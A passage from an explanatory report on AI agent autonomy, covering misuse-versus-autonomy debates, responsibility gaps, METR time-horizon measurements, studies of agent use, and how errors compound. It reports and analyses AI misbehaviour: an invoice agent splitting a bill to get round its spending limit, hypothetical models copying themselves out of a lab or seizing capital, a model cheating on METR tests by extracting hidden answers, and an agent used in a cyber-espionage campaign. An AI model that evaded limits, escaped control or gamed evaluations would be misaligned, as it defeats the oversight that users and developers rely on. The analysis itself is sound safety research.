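Chin reviews many such schemes and finds the choice of categories fairly subjective. One scheme has four categories: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The misread decimal point would fall under mistakes, and the split payment perhaps under misalignment.

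Chin's solution is to describe each risk along seven dimensions instead of assigning it to a single category. One dimension is intent, meaning whether anyone wanted the harm. Another is the entity the risk comes from, which can be a person, an AI system or both. This approach allows for unintended harm from a person's blunder as well as intended harm carried out almost entirely by an agent. Autonomy then becomes a matter of degree in both misuse and malfunction.

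This is more accurate than any list of categories, but less convenient for a regulator who has to decide which team handles which risk. The lists can't prove that autonomy should be a separate category, but they show that people who manage these risks professionally rarely think misuse covers everything.

### The "red herring" objection

In an online post from August 2023, Davidmanheim raised a more basic objection, that the whole question is confused. Davidmanheim used four scenarios set in 2028 to argue that the line between an autonomous agent and a simple goal-directed system is blurry, and so is the line between misuse and "real" AI risk.

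In one scenario, a financial firm trains a model to trade, tells it to use only the money allotted to it, and gives it unrestricted access to the market and access to much of the firm's data. Some of the most profitable strategies it finds would normally be illegal, such as trading ahead of the firm's own customers. Any reviewers look only for obvious wrongdoing, and nobody realises what has happened. Davidmanheim considers this closer to a badly specified goal than to autonomy, and thinks the firm is almost certainly negligent.

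In another scenario, a terrorist group or something similar wants to blackmail a government into freeing a prisoner. It tells an agent to devise a plan, keep it secret and present it before carrying it out. The agent proposes to kidnap an official and, to check that this is feasible, arranges a trial run on an arbitrary person. The contractors it hires believe they are helping with a surprise birthday party. The group then decides the plan is too risky, shuts down the machine and erases the logs. It never learns that the trial run has left someone locked in a rented room without food or water. Davidmanheim calls this an accident during misuse, and notes that the same initiative would look clever if the party had been real.

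The third story takes place in an AI laboratory, where testers ask a partly trained model to build an autonomous version of itself. The model copies itself out of the laboratory, while the testers conclude that it has failed. The copy then tries to work out what an autonomous AI would do. Most countries have banned such systems, so it infers that it must be malevolent and starts to hide and gather resources.

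Finally, the builders of a new system instruct it to be self-aware and choose its own goals. It soon earns its own money. At first it checks in with people, but after three months the builders no longer know what it is doing. Their company receives large dividends, so they keep quiet. The system eventually controls almost all the capital on Earth.

Davidmanheim points out that all of these systems were following instructions, or went beyond them as an overenthusiastic subordinate might. If following instructions rules out autonomy, probably nothing could be autonomous. Well-known kinds of failure and incautious use are enough to produce the danger, even if no machine develops a will of its own. Davidmanheim concludes that autonomy is "mostly a red-herring" in deciding whether a risk is misuse.

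If misuse means intended harm, the good-user test suggests that three of the four scenarios fall outside it. The kidnapping would not have happened if the group had meant well. But the trading firm, the testers and the builders of the self-directed system did not set out to hurt anyone, and checks on malicious customers would not have stopped any of them.

Davidmanheim uses "misuse" more broadly, to include accidental misuse. Other definitions also vary. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, defines misuse risks as those that arise from human decisions and actions rather than from autonomous systems. Under this definition, it is unclear whether a careless order to an autonomous system counts as misuse.

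Part of the objection holds under any definition, because in every scenario somebody gave a reckless instruction or granted reckless access and could have acted differently. The argument for a separate category shows that harm can occur without malicious intent, but not that nobody was at fault. Much of the prevention may consist of deciding which orders and account access each person can give an agent.

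### How speakers divide

Davidmanheim also believes that confused terms make people talk past one another. Evidence from podcast interviews suggests that the disagreement is about more than vocabulary. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract guests' reasoning about AI risk from 491 Lex Fridman Podcast episodes released between 2018 and 2026. They split each opinion into a conclusion and the chain of premises behind it, then grouped each side's chains by the questions they addressed.

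One of those questions was whether the danger comes from human misuse or from autonomous AI. Eight speakers on the optimistic side argued that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, so any danger to civilisation comes from the people who direct them. Four said the real risk is that AI will amplify existing social and economic harms.

The pessimists under the same heading mostly worried about people too. The largest group, seven speakers, feared that a few states or organisations would use AI to control whole populations. Three feared that AI would help people who want to cause as much harm as possible. The two sides therefore shared some concern about human actors, but differed over whether misuse replaces the danger from autonomous systems or adds to it. Pessimists who feared the systems themselves mostly appear under other questions, such as whether people can engineer an AI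 system's motives and keep it under control.

Koçak and colleagues also looked for the roots of disagreement in the whole debate about existential risk, the risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. Claims about cause and effect made up about 29% of the premises but 40% of the root disagreements, and forecasts made up 11% and 26%. Definitions made up about the same share of both.

The guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, and these percentages cover far more than misuse. Language models did the sorting, although two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains and accepted 196 without reservation. If the pattern holds for misuse and autonomy, agreeing on terms would clear up some confusion, but the two sides would still expect different things to happen.

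### Is it just malfunction?

A sceptic can accept that the split payment wasn't misuse and still see nothing new in it. Software has always done things its makers didn't want, and engineers have methods for finding and fixing these faults.

The best reply is that an agent, unlike a faulty car brake, can try another way to reach its goal when the first is blocked. When a payment system refuses an agent's request, the refusal goes into the model's prompt like any other result, and the model may next try to get around it. The agent can come to treat a spending limit or an approval step as another obstacle to its goal. In the worst case, the obstacle is a person trying to correct or stop the agent, which is why loss of control is part of this debate.

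Chin distinguishes the risk that a model fails at something people want from the risk that it succeeds at something they don't want. The misread decimal point is a failure of skill, while the split payment took some skill, since the agent had to find a way to pay a large bill under a small limit.

Better technology therefore affects the two differently. A model that reads invoices more accurately will misplace fewer decimal points, but one that plans better may split more payments, because a weaker model might never have found the trick. Improving a machine's performance is one of the main ways engineers prevent accidents, but here it could make things worse unless developers also improve what the agent aims at and which limits it respects.

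This reply covers only some of the harm that agents cause. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the agents that failed to follow up an unclear reply from a payment system were doing the job badly, not working around anything. A sceptic could also trace the split payment to incomplete instructions, a familiar kind of fault. If the manager had written "never divide a bill to avoid the limit", the agent might well have obeyed. But the manager would have had to think of the trick first, and a more capable agent has more tricks available.

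Whether to call this a separate category or a special kind of malfunction is partly a matter of convenience. Bengio and colleagues' arrangement is reasonable as long as nobody concludes that more reliable agents will solve the problem.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly against treating AI as exceptional, comparing it to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, because organisations adapt slowly to new methods and are especially cautious where mistakes have serious consequences.

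Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change the world outside the machine. People can let capability grow while withholding power by restricting an agent's permissions, monitoring and auditing its work, and installing automatic cut-offs, much as they already do with other dangerous machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI systems in these ways to become a growing share of human work.

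Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would put a badly misaligned system in charge of anything important. In the usual story, an AI system takes an order too literally and causes a global catastrophe by carrying it out. They argue that a system would first have to work reliably on less important jobs, and that one with so little common sense would fail at those.

All of this is compatible with sorting risks by cause. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment separately, along with systemic harms that fall short of catastrophe. They dispute how much weight to give catastrophic misalignment, which they regard as speculative, and they oppose policies that treat it as the main danger.

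Their account fits the invoice agent fairly well. The firm didn't give the agent control of its bank account on the first day, and its limit of 5,000 euros withholds power from the agent. The argument about early failure is less convincing, because it works best for clumsy agents. The agent that split the bill might have paid every small invoice correctly for a year, because the clerk had never held back a large bill until it was nearly overdue. Amodei makes the general point that a problem can arise in training but not show up in testing or small-scale use, because models behave differently in different circumstances.

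The argument also assumes that people will withhold power, but the firm hands over more with every setting. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that insurers, regulators and bad experiences will make managers stop in time. That is a prediction about institutions, and firms that handle invoices may behave differently from those that run power stations.

### Danger without agency

Other critics think the focus on autonomy distracts from a danger that could arrive sooner. An AI system might cause a catastrophe by combining great skill with an ability to plan and an understanding of how power works, but it doesn't need all three. A person could do the planning and use a highly skilled system with no aims of its own for everything else. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no agency, and its makers provided the strategy. On this view, people could use AI to cause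 a disaster as soon as it is skilled enough, even if nobody ever builds an autonomous system.

This is a good reason to take misuse seriously, but autonomy still adds a separate category of risk. People who direct an AI system have to communicate with it and with each other, which investigators can detect. They are also subject to police, courts and treaties, and their limited attention restricts how many systems each of them can direct. None of these checks applies to a system that acts without direction.

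A real case has since challenged the point about attention. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded against a few of them.

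People chose the targets and set up the system that ran the agent. The agent then did 80 to 90% of the work, returning to its operators at various points for review and further direction. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. At its busiest, the agent made thousands of requests, often several per second, a pace human hackers could not have matched.

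Under the good-user test, this case is misuse, because without the group's intentions nobody would have attacked the thirty organisations, though it looks like a case of autonomy if judged by who did the work. Anthropic also treats it as misuse, and aimed its response mostly at the users. It banned their accounts, warned the affected organisations, worked with the authorities and improved its detection of malicious activity. How much of the work an agent does is therefore separate from where the intent comes from, as in Chin's scheme.

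Autonomy still affected how much harm the group could do. An operator who has to make only five decisions per campaign can run many campaigns at once, so human attention limits misuse less than it used to. Autonomy also brought malfunctions that hindered the group. Claude sometimes invented login details or claimed to have found secret information that was public.

A different error could have hurt bystanders. If the agent had strayed into the systems of a hospital that nobody had targeted, it would have caused an unintended harm in the course of an intended one, like the abandonment of the kidnapping victim in Davidmanheim's scenario. Banning the group's accounts would have prevented that as well. Measures against misuse can stop an agent's accidents when a malicious user is behind the agent, but the invoice agent has no such user to ban.

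### Who is responsible

When an autonomous system causes harm, there may also be nobody obvious to blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people can be responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. For most machines, the manufacturer or the operator meets this condition. But when a machine changes its own behaviour by learning from experience, neither can predict what it will do. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

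The split payment comes close to this. The manager gave a sensible order, the clerk never saw the payment, and the developer built a general-purpose agent without knowing this firm or its suppliers. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a related "many hands" problem under the AI Act. The Act divides duties among the company that provides the model, the company that builds a system around it and the organisation that uses the system. Each knows things the others don't, and agents widen these gaps in knowledge.

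Someone can still be blamed when there is a gap in responsibility. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents in which the blame fell on a human operator who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's cases, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

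The Uber crash of 2018 shows that blame in such cases can be shared. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, but Uber's engineers had disabled the emergency braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A clerk in Setting B, who approves 400 payments a month, could easily end up in a similar position after approving a bad one.

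Asking who decided to let the machine act alone closes some of the gap. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite that nobody could have predicted, because the owner chose to keep the dog and to let it off the lead. Feng and colleagues' view of autonomy as a design decision supports this approach, since someone has to make the decision. In the invoice case, that would be whoever moved the agent to Setting C.

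The law can decide who pays even without finding anyone careless. It is harder to say who deserves moral blame when everyone involved acted reasonably. Large organisations have long had this problem, because they spread decisions so widely that no single person answers for the result. But an AI agent also chooses some of the steps itself, and no court can fine or imprison it, so deterrence has to work on the people who decide how much it may do alone.

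## How autonomy grows in ability and in use

The firm with the invoice agent can make the agent more autonomous in two ways. It can install a better model that can close a whole month's accounts, or it can keep the old model and let it pay small bills without approval. Researchers measure ability by testing models, and use by studying what people let agents do. Both are growing, but people mostly seem to grant agents less autonomy than the agents could handle.

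### Timing people to measure machines

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of ability. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person, because they wanted a unit that would work for both weak and strong models and that outsiders could understand.

1. They timed people on most of their 170 tasks. The participants worked in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and had about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary one.
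2. They ran each AI agent about eight times on every task and counted each run as a success or a failure.
3. For each agent, they fitted an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. On a logarithmic scale, going from one minute to two is as big a step as going from one hour to two.
4. They read off the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. This is the agent's time horizon.

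One of the shortest tasks, picking out the shell script (a list of commands for the computer) from four files, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours.

The curve has the formula

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the task's length for a person, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the difference between the logarithms is zero, and σ(0) is 0.5. For an agent with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86, using natural logarithms, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on a 24-minute task and a 20% chance on a ten-hour one. That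 is a realistic slope, since Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the one for 50%.

An agent's two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation publishes its measurements, explicitly rejects the common reading that the agent can work alone for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. A GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes always solved roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, and never solved another third.

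METR's task times also reflect how fast newcomers work, because the people it timed had never seen the projects. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors make some real repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's regular maintainers.

Many short jobs don't count as one long task. METR gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which it would treat as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, the invoice agent's 400 bills are 400 short tasks, however many weeks it spends on them unsupervised.

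### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days over that period, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Newer models were better at reasoning, using tools and recovering from mistakes. The researchers examined 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and found that in 12 of them the agent kept repeating an action that didn't work. They found this in only two of the 32 failed runs they examined by o1, a later model.

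In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed about the same, at 196 days, but it was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Some of this acceleration came from the change of tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

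| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

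The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 surprised even people who follow these measurements closely. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and it reached half that within weeks (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the best models had by then solved nearly everything in the test.

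The wide intervals at the bottom of the table have the same cause. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those; the other 26 times are estimates. In May 2026, METR added a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

A month later, METR (2026) had a different problem measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. The model was able to reach the answers by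 cheating, just as the invoice agent was able to pay a disputed bill in two halves, but the tests were not meant to measure that ability.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November to include tasks that take people far longer than the old ones did. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish, measured in human working time, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

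### How far to trust the trend

Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the times people took to complete tasks, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

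Multiplying the time a task takes a human by ten may not always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI models from the data instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This may account for some of the rapid progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it can't explain the later rise from one hour to a working week.

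A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Most are software tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents inside AI companies that complete projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, but do much worse when a project needs strategic judgment. The November update also included tests of judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

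Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google had released about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. These findings don't refute the growth in ability, but a manager shouldn't assume that a model with a one-week horizon can take over any week of an employee's job.

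### How long people leave an agent alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how much freedom people give agents, using records from Claude Code and from the interface through which other companies connect Claude to their products. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code. In the interface records, it can study individual tool requests from thousands of customers but can't link them into sessions.

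The researchers measured the length of turns in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest turns changed most. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

This growth was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. If limited ability had been holding people back, each better model should have produced a sudden rise. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work, while the product also improved. After mid-January the longest turns got somewhat shorter. Anthropic offers two hypotheses to explain this. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have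 gone back from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

People also changed how they supervised the agent. Claude Code asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. Users who approve each action in advance have little reason to interrupt, but those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong, so the higher rate suggests that many of them are still watching.

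The agent also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason it stopped was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to request approval. Anthropic leaves open whether it stopped at the right moments.

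Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and occasionally more than a hundred. Experts in the subject got 12 actions per instruction, and novices got five. The users who delegated most were therefore often the ones best able to recognise a bad result.

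### What the agents were doing

The data from other companies' products cover a wider range of uses. In a sample of 998,481 tool requests, 80% seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a need for approval. In 73%, a person appeared to be involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Those averages are reassuring, though 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions. People also had some part in 87% of requests on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the computer can run).

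Anthropic had Claude classify the requests, and for privacy reasons the researchers couldn't read most of the data. When they checked the method, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a request as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. The figures could also be too low, because a customer may have a person review the agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic can't see. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests or simulations.

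The study also covers only one company's models over a few months, and nearly half of the requests came from software engineering. Judging each request separately is another difficulty, because raising the invoice agent's spending limit is easy to reverse, but the payments it makes under the new limit may not be.

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) looked beyond a single company by studying 177,436 tools for AI agents, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Many developers publish these tools using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Stein sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something, for example by editing a file or sending money.

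Over those 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total usage. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Most action tools served medium-stakes work, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast. Stein measured usage by counting downloads, which was possible for 42,498 of the tools, but a developer may download a tool that no agent ever uses. Software development accounted for 90% of the downloads.

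An action tool also doesn't by itself make an agent autonomous, since the invoice agent needs the same payment tool in Settings B and C. Stein's figures show that developers are giving agents the tools to act, and Anthropic's give some idea of how often people let agents act unchecked.

### Is there an overhang?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It contrasts METR's estimate of a nearly five-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 with the longest turns in Claude Code, which last about 42 minutes. It also warns that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, which matters more than the gap between them.

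If an agent works five times as fast as a person, it does three and a half hours of human work in a 42-minute turn. That is not far short of METR's five hours, the task length at which the agent fails half the time, so the longest turns may be close to the limit of what the model could do. Most turns are much shorter, but a turn also ends when the agent finishes, so a 45-second turn may only mean that someone asked for something small. A sensible user would also want better than even odds of success before leaving the agent to work unsupervised.

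Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, by Claude's own assessment of the sessions, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Together with the smooth rise in turn length, this makes some overhang likely, at least in software. Its size is unknown, and for work that needs judgment there may be none. The clerk who still checks every bill may know of weaknesses in the agent that benchmarks miss.

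### Why people hand over work in steps

Few people give a new agent full autonomy at once, partly because they have not yet seen how well it works. A user who has approved a hundred sensible edits has reason to let the next hundred through without review. The rise in automatic approval over hundreds of sessions fits this pattern, but some of it may have nothing to do with trust. New users start with manual approval on and may take a while to change the setting.

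Trust in AI agents should grow at different speeds in different lines of work. A programmer can run an agent's code and see whether it works. In law, medicine or finance, as Anthropic notes, checking a result may take as much expertise as producing it, so each success is harder to confirm. A firm in these fields may still become confident in an agent, but partly because no one has complained.

Approvals also take time, and they take more as the agent becomes able to do more. Suppose the invoice agent took ten actions per bill, about as many as Claude Code takes per instruction, and the clerk spent 30 seconds approving each. For 400 bills, approvals would take 33 hours a month, as long as the clerk spent checking and sending the payments in Setting A, so the agent's extra work would save no time. The firm can save time only by having the clerk approve whole payments, then only large ones,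 and each change leaves more steps unchecked. People who have to approve too much may also stop reading what they approve.

Competition also puts pressure on firms to delegate more to AI agents. If a rival's agent pays small bills on its own, the rival needs fewer hours in its accounts department and can charge its customers less. The firm's managers might feel they have to drop some checks, even if they would prefer to keep them all. None of these usage studies compares firms that delegated with competitors that didn't, so it remains uncertain how strong this pressure is in practice. The same pressure has been central to an older argument about whether AI systems need to act at all.

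### Could AI have stayed a tool?

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of a research group that feared powerful AI agents. Karnofsky argued that the group had neglected a safer design, an AI system that works as a tool rather than an agent. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, but the driver decides whether to take it. An advanced AI tool could calculate which action would best serve some purpose, explain it and list the alternatives. An agent would make the same calculation and carry out the action. Karnofsky expected such tools to be very useful, and thought they could help researchers deal with the dangers of agents before anyone built one.

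Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in 2016 with *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern first argued on economic grounds that whoever lets an AI system act directly will outcompete those who use it as a tool, because a tool has to wait for a person, who is slow and expensive. In high-speed trading, for example, the opportunity is gone before a human can read the recommendation.

The second argument was that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose what to look up, which calculation to run and which experiment to try will learn more than one that only processes what people give it. For example, a coding agent that can run its program, read the error message and try again will fix faults it would have missed if limited to a single answer. Restricting a system to giving advice may therefore also make its advice worse.

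Gwern's prediction that agents would outcompete purely advisory AI has mostly been correct. The leading AI companies sell agents, tools that take actions have overtaken tools that only read or analyse, and experienced users turn off the approval step more often than beginners do. Purely advisory systems are still useful, but they have not become the standard form of advanced AI.

The lag between ability and use nevertheless supports part of Karnofsky's case. People still make most of the planning decisions in Claude Code, and the longest turns have not jumped with each new model. Neither would be likely if competition forced everyone to delegate as much as the technology allowed. Users evidently have some freedom to delegate less, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Many have also found a middle way that neither side of the old dispute discussed much, in which they set the direction, let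 the agent act and interrupt when necessary.

A delay doesn't refute Gwern's argument, which was about where the pressure leads, because people can delegate late and still keep delegating. The overhang also makes the slow arrival of better models a weaker safeguard than it might seem. Even if AI companies stopped releasing new models, the firm could immediately move its existing agent from Setting B to Setting C.

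## How errors build up when fewer steps are checked

As an agent becomes more autonomous, its ordinary mistakes can do more harm, even if it has no aims of its own. Suppose the invoice agent misreads one digit of a new supplier's account number and saves it in the supplier file. In Setting B, the clerk may spot the wrong number before the first payment goes out. In Setting C, the agent uses it for every bill under 5,000 euros from that supplier. It makes no further mistakes, but each payment goes to a stranger. By the time the supplier complains, the firm may have a dozen payments to recover.

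### How small error rates multiply

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a job has n steps that must all go right, the chance of completing the job is

P(success) = p^n

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step completes a ten-step job about 90% of the time, but a 100-step job only 37% of the time. To complete the longer job about 90% of the time, it would have to be right 99.9% of the time at each step. These figures assume that any mistake ruins the job and that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next.

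Checks limit how far a mistake can spread. Take the 99% agent and a 100-step job, and suppose that every check finds and corrects whatever has gone wrong. In an unchecked stretch of n steps, the average number of steps that are wrong or come after a mistake is

n − (p + p^2 + … + p^n)

If a person checks after every ten steps, about five steps in the whole job may rest on an error. If the person checks only at the end, that number rises to about 37, roughly seven times as many, even though the agent is equally skilled.

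### The half-life of an agent

Most real jobs don't divide neatly into steps. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore counted in minutes, using METR's measurements of how long tasks take a person. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, and an agent's 50% time horizon would be its half-life. If t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon, then

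P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work.

To find the longest task that the agent completes with probability q, set the formula equal to q and solve for t:

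t = h × ln(1/q) / ln 2

The length of task an agent can complete 80% of the time is 0.32 times its 50% horizon, the length it can complete half the time. For a 99% success rate, it is about one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon could be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person up to about 14 minutes. A firm might well want better than 99% reliability from an agent that pays its bills.

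Ord estimated that, with horizons doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. At the more recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, the delay would be just under two years.

### Testing the constant failure rate

METR publishes horizons at both 50% and 80% success, so the predicted ratio of 0.32 is easy to check. METR reported the figures for the two GPT models below in November 2025, and Ord quotes the figures for Claude. All three pairs come from METR's original tasks, which gave GPT-5 a shorter horizon than the enlarged task set did.

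| Model | Horizon at 50% | Horizon at 80% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 26 minutes | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.19 |

The ratios all miss the prediction in the same direction, though no single pair would refute it. The 80% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, could be anywhere from 9 to 80 minutes. Kwa and colleagues also found a four- to sixfold gap between the two horizons, which means ratios of 0.17 to 0.25.

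The gap was even wider for Claude Opus 4.6, with early estimates of 14.5 hours and 63 minutes. After METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, the longer estimate fell to about 12 hours. Horizons this long are hard to measure, so the ratio of the shorter estimate to the longer one, which is below 0.1, is weak evidence.

Agents fail more often than the constant-rate model predicts on tasks well below their 50% horizon, and less often on tasks well above it. This is a disadvantage for most businesses, which want short jobs done reliably more than long ones done half the time.

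In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after a new analysis of METR's data. That analysis adds a number k to the formula:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6, and the estimate for people is 0.37. A k of 0.6 implies an 80% horizon 0.15 times as long as the 50% horizon. That ratio is too low for the three pairs in the table, whereas the ratio implied by a constant failure rate is too high.

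The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, three curves give the following task lengths. The last column uses METR's S-shaped curve with a typical slope (a β of 0.86).

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes | 3 hours 12 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes |
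| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second | 19 seconds |

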